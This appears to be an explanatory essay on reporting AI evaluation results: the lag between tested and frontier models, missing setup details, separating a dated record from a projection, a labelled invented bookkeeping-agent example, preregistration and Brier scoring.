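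The most capable model tested in each paper was compared with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper's most capable model was roughly ten months behind. The gap also widened by about four points a year.

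The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not report when they tested the models. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.8 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had scores, the median was 3.5 points. This figure doesn't rely on assumed dates, but researchers careful enough to report the date may also be more likely to test recent models. The evidence that papers lag behind is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the gap's size.

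Papers also left out much of the test set-up. Of those whose full text could be read, 18.4 per cent gave the date of testing. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent reported whether it was on. Yet about 52 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. A language model classified the abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected the resulting percentage using 231 papers that two people had also classified.

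### How a correct result becomes a false claim

None of this shows that the papers' results are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests and a newer model might fail in the same way. They describe an imaginary study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, without tools, web search or a reasoning mode. The model does badly, and the methods section leaves out the model version and the software used to run the test. In the abstract, the result becomes "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper changes "LLMs" to "AI", and a doctor who reads the article in 2026 decides that current systems cannot diagnose patients. Each step stays fairly close to the one before it, but the doctor's conclusion is about systems the study did not test.

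Papers were already citing old results as evidence about current systems before ChatGPT. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) traces citations of a 2017 paper which showed that adding misleading sentences to a text could make reading-comprehension systems answer wrongly. An award-winning paper from 2020 cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems". By then, the best score on one version of the test had risen from 39 to 69. In a sample of ten papers on models' weaknesses from a 2021 conference, the models were typically almost three years old.

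Bowman argues that old failures need more care than old successes, because developers try to preserve what works and fix what doesn't. This is a reasonable default, but successes do not always carry over. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

### A claim in two parts

Writing the record and the projection as separate statements makes it harder to confuse them. The form can be short:

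- Record: On [date], [model version] attempted [number] tasks from [source], [number] times each, using [scaffold] with [budget] per attempt. By [scoring method], it succeeded on [number].
- Projection: On [new tasks or conditions], we expect it to succeed [rate] of the time, with a range of [low] to [high], assuming [conditions]. [Observation] would count against this.

The model version should be the provider's exact identifier. Many papers in the audit named only "ChatGPT", which has run on many different models. Gringras and Salahshoor normally treated that name as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points when they inferred the model from each paper's date instead. Carro and colleagues would also record whether anyone had fine-tuned the model.

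The name of a benchmark can be just as ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". MATH is a family of several benchmarks, and the figure is GPT-5's accuracy on advanced problems in one of them, MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In the paper's collection of about 100,000 published results, 96.5 per cent of model and benchmark pairs lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second result to compare.

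A projection should include the assumptions that would change the predicted rate if they were false. It should also include an observation that would count against it and that somebody is going to make. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems. A score below 60 per cent, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has that skill, because the test is easier than the real work. When evaluators state this in advance, readers know which result would change the evaluators' minds.

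### An invented bookkeeping case

In this invented example, a vendor tests a bookkeeping agent in September 2026 on 120 tasks, once each, with a limit of 1 million tokens per attempt. Eighty tasks are routine, such as matching payments to invoices, and the other 40 are hard, such as reconciling an account when some documents are missing. The agent passes an automatic check on 72 of the routine tasks (90 per cent) and 18 of the hard ones (45 per cent), for a total of 90 out of 120 (75 per cent). An accounting firm wants to know how often it could accept the agent's work without changes.

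If the tasks are independent, sampling error alone gives a range of 67 to 82 per cent. But only 40 per cent of the firm's jobs are routine. Reweighting the vendor's results to match that mix gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 45% = 63%, with a range of 53 to 73 per cent. The range is wider because the estimate now depends mostly on the 40 hard tasks.

The firm's hard jobs also take people about twice as long as the vendor's. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for software, doubling the length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The success rate on hard jobs falls from 45 to 35 per cent, and the overall rate to 57 per cent. Nobody has measured the slope for bookkeeping, so the firm considers everything from no effect to a halving of the odds. With sampling error included, the range for the overall rate is 45 to 73 per cent.

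The firm would pay for 5 million tokens per job. According to the vendor's logs, 12 of the 22 failures on hard tasks occurred because the agent ran out of tokens. This is plausible, since AISI found that software and cybersecurity tasks that take a person an hour typically take an agent millions of tokens. Nobody has rerun the 12 tasks, so with a larger budget the agent might complete all of them or none. If it completed six, its success rate on the vendor's hard tasks would be 60 per cent, and the firm's overall estimate would be 66 per cent after the same adjustment for difficulty. If it completed all 12 and the firm's jobs were no harder for it than the vendor's tasks, the overall rate could be as high as 89 per cent. The bottom of the range stays at 45 per cent.

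The firm then runs a small trial. It draws 60 jobs at random from the past year's work and gives the agent one attempt at each, with the larger budget. A senior bookkeeper accepts 36 of the results without changes: 23 of the 25 routine jobs and 13 of the 35 hard ones.

| Evidence | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | 75% | 67–82% |
| Adjusted for the firm's mix of work | 63% | 53–73% |
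| Adjusted for harder jobs as well | 57% | 45–73% |
| Adjusted for the larger budget as well | 66% | 45–89% |
| Trial of 60 of the firm's own jobs | 60% | 47–71% |

The vendor's range is the narrowest in the table, but it applies only to the vendor's tasks, budget and scoring. The adjustments widened the range because each one depended on something the firm did not know. The trial narrowed it again because the firm no longer had to guess how its mix of work, its harder jobs or the larger budget would affect the result.

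A forecast for the next batch of work needs a slightly wider range than the trial's, because the new batch will have some luck of its own. For the next 100 jobs, the firm should expect about 60 acceptable results, with a range of 44 to 76. It can now write both parts of the claim:

- Record: In October 2026 version 3.1 of the agent attempted 60 jobs drawn at random from our past year's work, once each, using the vendor's standard software and up to 5 million tokens per job. A senior bookkeeper accepted 36 without changes.
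- Projection: We expect to accept about 60 of the next 100 jobs without changes, with a range of 44 to 76, if the version, budget, reviewing standard and mix of work stay the same. A number outside that range would count against this.

### Rewriting six sentences

The sentences on the left are invented, but similar ones are common in press releases, papers and commentary. The first three overstate what the evidence supports and the last three understate it. The rewrites about METR and the Remote Labor Index use real results described earlier, and the other four use invented figures.

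| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Press release: "Our agent automates three quarters of bookkeeping." | "Our agent completed 90 of 120 test tasks in September 2026. We have not yet measured how much of a client's work it can do." |
| News report: "AI can now do a week of anyone's work." | "In METR's November 2026 tests, recent models finished some self-contained tasks that would take a person about a week. Most of the human times were estimates." |
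| Paper: "AI diagnoses patients as well as doctors do." | "The model matched the average score of 12 doctors on 50 written cases. It did not examine patients or choose which questions to ask." |
| Paper: "Language models fail at clinical diagnosis." | "GPT-4o mini, without tools, correctly diagnosed 31 of 100 written cases in March 2025. We did not test the stronger models then available." |
| Commentary: "AI can do only 2.5 per cent of freelance work." | "The best agent at the Remote Labor Index's release matched professionals on 2.5 per cent of its projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 16.1 per cent." |
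| Paper: "Language models do not understand negation." | "The model answered 60 of 500 questions containing negation correctly. We had chosen questions that a similar model got wrong." |

The last example is a mistake Bowman found in several papers. If test writers keep only the questions a model gets wrong, that model scores zero by design and similar models will score badly too. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it.

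A headline can't fit all the details in the rewrites, but it can still name the model or use the past tense. "GPT-4o mini misdiagnosed most test cases" is about as short as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" and makes the doctor's mistake less likely.

### Recording a prediction before the test

People who already know a result can easily persuade themselves that they expected it. Preregistration means recording the predictions and the planned analysis, with a date, before running the test. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends it for AI research because it separates predictions from explanations that researchers think of afterwards. AI journals and conferences did not require it at the time.

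The firm could save its plan on a dated public page or send it to someone outside the company. The plan should fix which jobs the agent will attempt, how many times, who will judge the results, and what happens if a tool crashes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also recommends that researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since the chosen prompt may have scored best by luck. If a language model will grade the answers, they should also fix its version and instructions.

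In the *Frontier Lag* audit, for example, Gringras and Salahshoor registered in advance that a shrinking gap would count against their argument. They also predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best available. They reported that the data did not support this prediction, and they listed their departures from the plan, such as using a different language model to read the papers.

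Once the results are in, the firm can judge its predictions by their Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose the firm had made these five predictions before its trial:

| Job | Predicted chance of acceptance | Accepted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match March payments to invoices | 95% | Yes | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| Sort card expenses | 90% | Yes | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Prepare a tax return | 60% | No | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
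| Reconcile an account with missing invoices | 40% | Yes | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| Correct last year's depreciation | 20% | No | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.7725, so the Brier score, their average, is about 0.15. Predicting 50 per cent for every job would have scored 0.25, and predicting 60 per cent would have scored 0.24. The firm did better than both, but five predictions are far too few to show skill. If the agent had failed the first job, the score would have risen to 0.33.

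A forecaster cannot expect to improve the score by exaggerating. If the true chance of success is p and the forecast is q, *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the expected score as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. For a job with a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected score is 0.24 for a forecast of 60 per cent and 0.33 for a forecast of 90 per cent.

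A competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, tests such predictions on a larger scale. According to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, the competition is meant to help businesses, hospitals and schools judge whether a system suits their needs when they can run only a few tests. Entrants predict whether an AI system will correctly answer each question in a hidden benchmark, first with no graded answers to learn from and then with up to 31.

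For their entry, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate each system's accuracy from a description of the system and a few sample questions. In trial runs, this gave a Brier score of 0.199 before the first graded answer, compared with 0.250 for guessing 50 per cent. The improvement may be smaller for new tests, because on benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, its estimates ranked systems little better than ranking them by release date did.

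Shan and colleagues then update the estimate as graded answers arrive. They move it a quarter of the way towards 50 per cent, call the result m, and treat it as equivalent to four answers. After n answers, of which k are correct, the prediction is

(k + 4m) / (n + 4)

Before its trial, the bookkeeping firm estimated 66 per cent, which gives an m of 62 per cent. If the bookkeeper had accepted only one of the first three jobs, the prediction would have dropped to 50 per cent. After all 60 jobs, with 36 accepted, the prediction would be 60 per cent, and the starting estimate would hardly matter. A firm can therefore start with a rough guess, as long as it records the guess and keeps testing.

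### Cost, secrecy and the minimum report

Full reporting takes time, and developers often write their reports under pressure to release a model. *Reproducibility* cites research in which preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, although researchers still recommended it. Reuel and colleagues note that people have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand. Their system collects much of the information automatically and accepts incomplete records.

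Writing down settings that the evaluators already know takes little effort, however. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their standard's 28 criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many. Testing the best models costs more, so Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access. Researchers who can afford only an older model can still publish a useful result if they name the model and limit their conclusion to it.

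The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A report on biological weapons tests could help someone build a weapon, and publishing a private benchmark's questions would spoil it as a test of future models. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report. Developers can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts removed. Readers have to trust the independent body, but they can still learn how many questions there were, how the evaluators scored them and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance.

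Gringras and Salahshoor propose a minimum of about two sentences that give the exact model version, state whether the claim is about the best AI available or a particular class of model, and report whether reasoning was on. A companion document to their checklist instead treats the model version and the test date as the essentials, and they have not yet reconciled the two. The date is short enough to include either way.

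Even with the date, two sentences would identify the system but leave out most of its track record. A minimum report should also give the source and number of tasks, the number of attempts per task, the scaffold, the token budget, the scoring method and the number of successes. If the writer generalizes to other tasks or models, one more sentence should give the predicted rate and the main assumption behind it. The writer can most safely leave out the confidence interval, because a reader can calculate a rough one from "90 of 120" but can't work out the token budget from the score.
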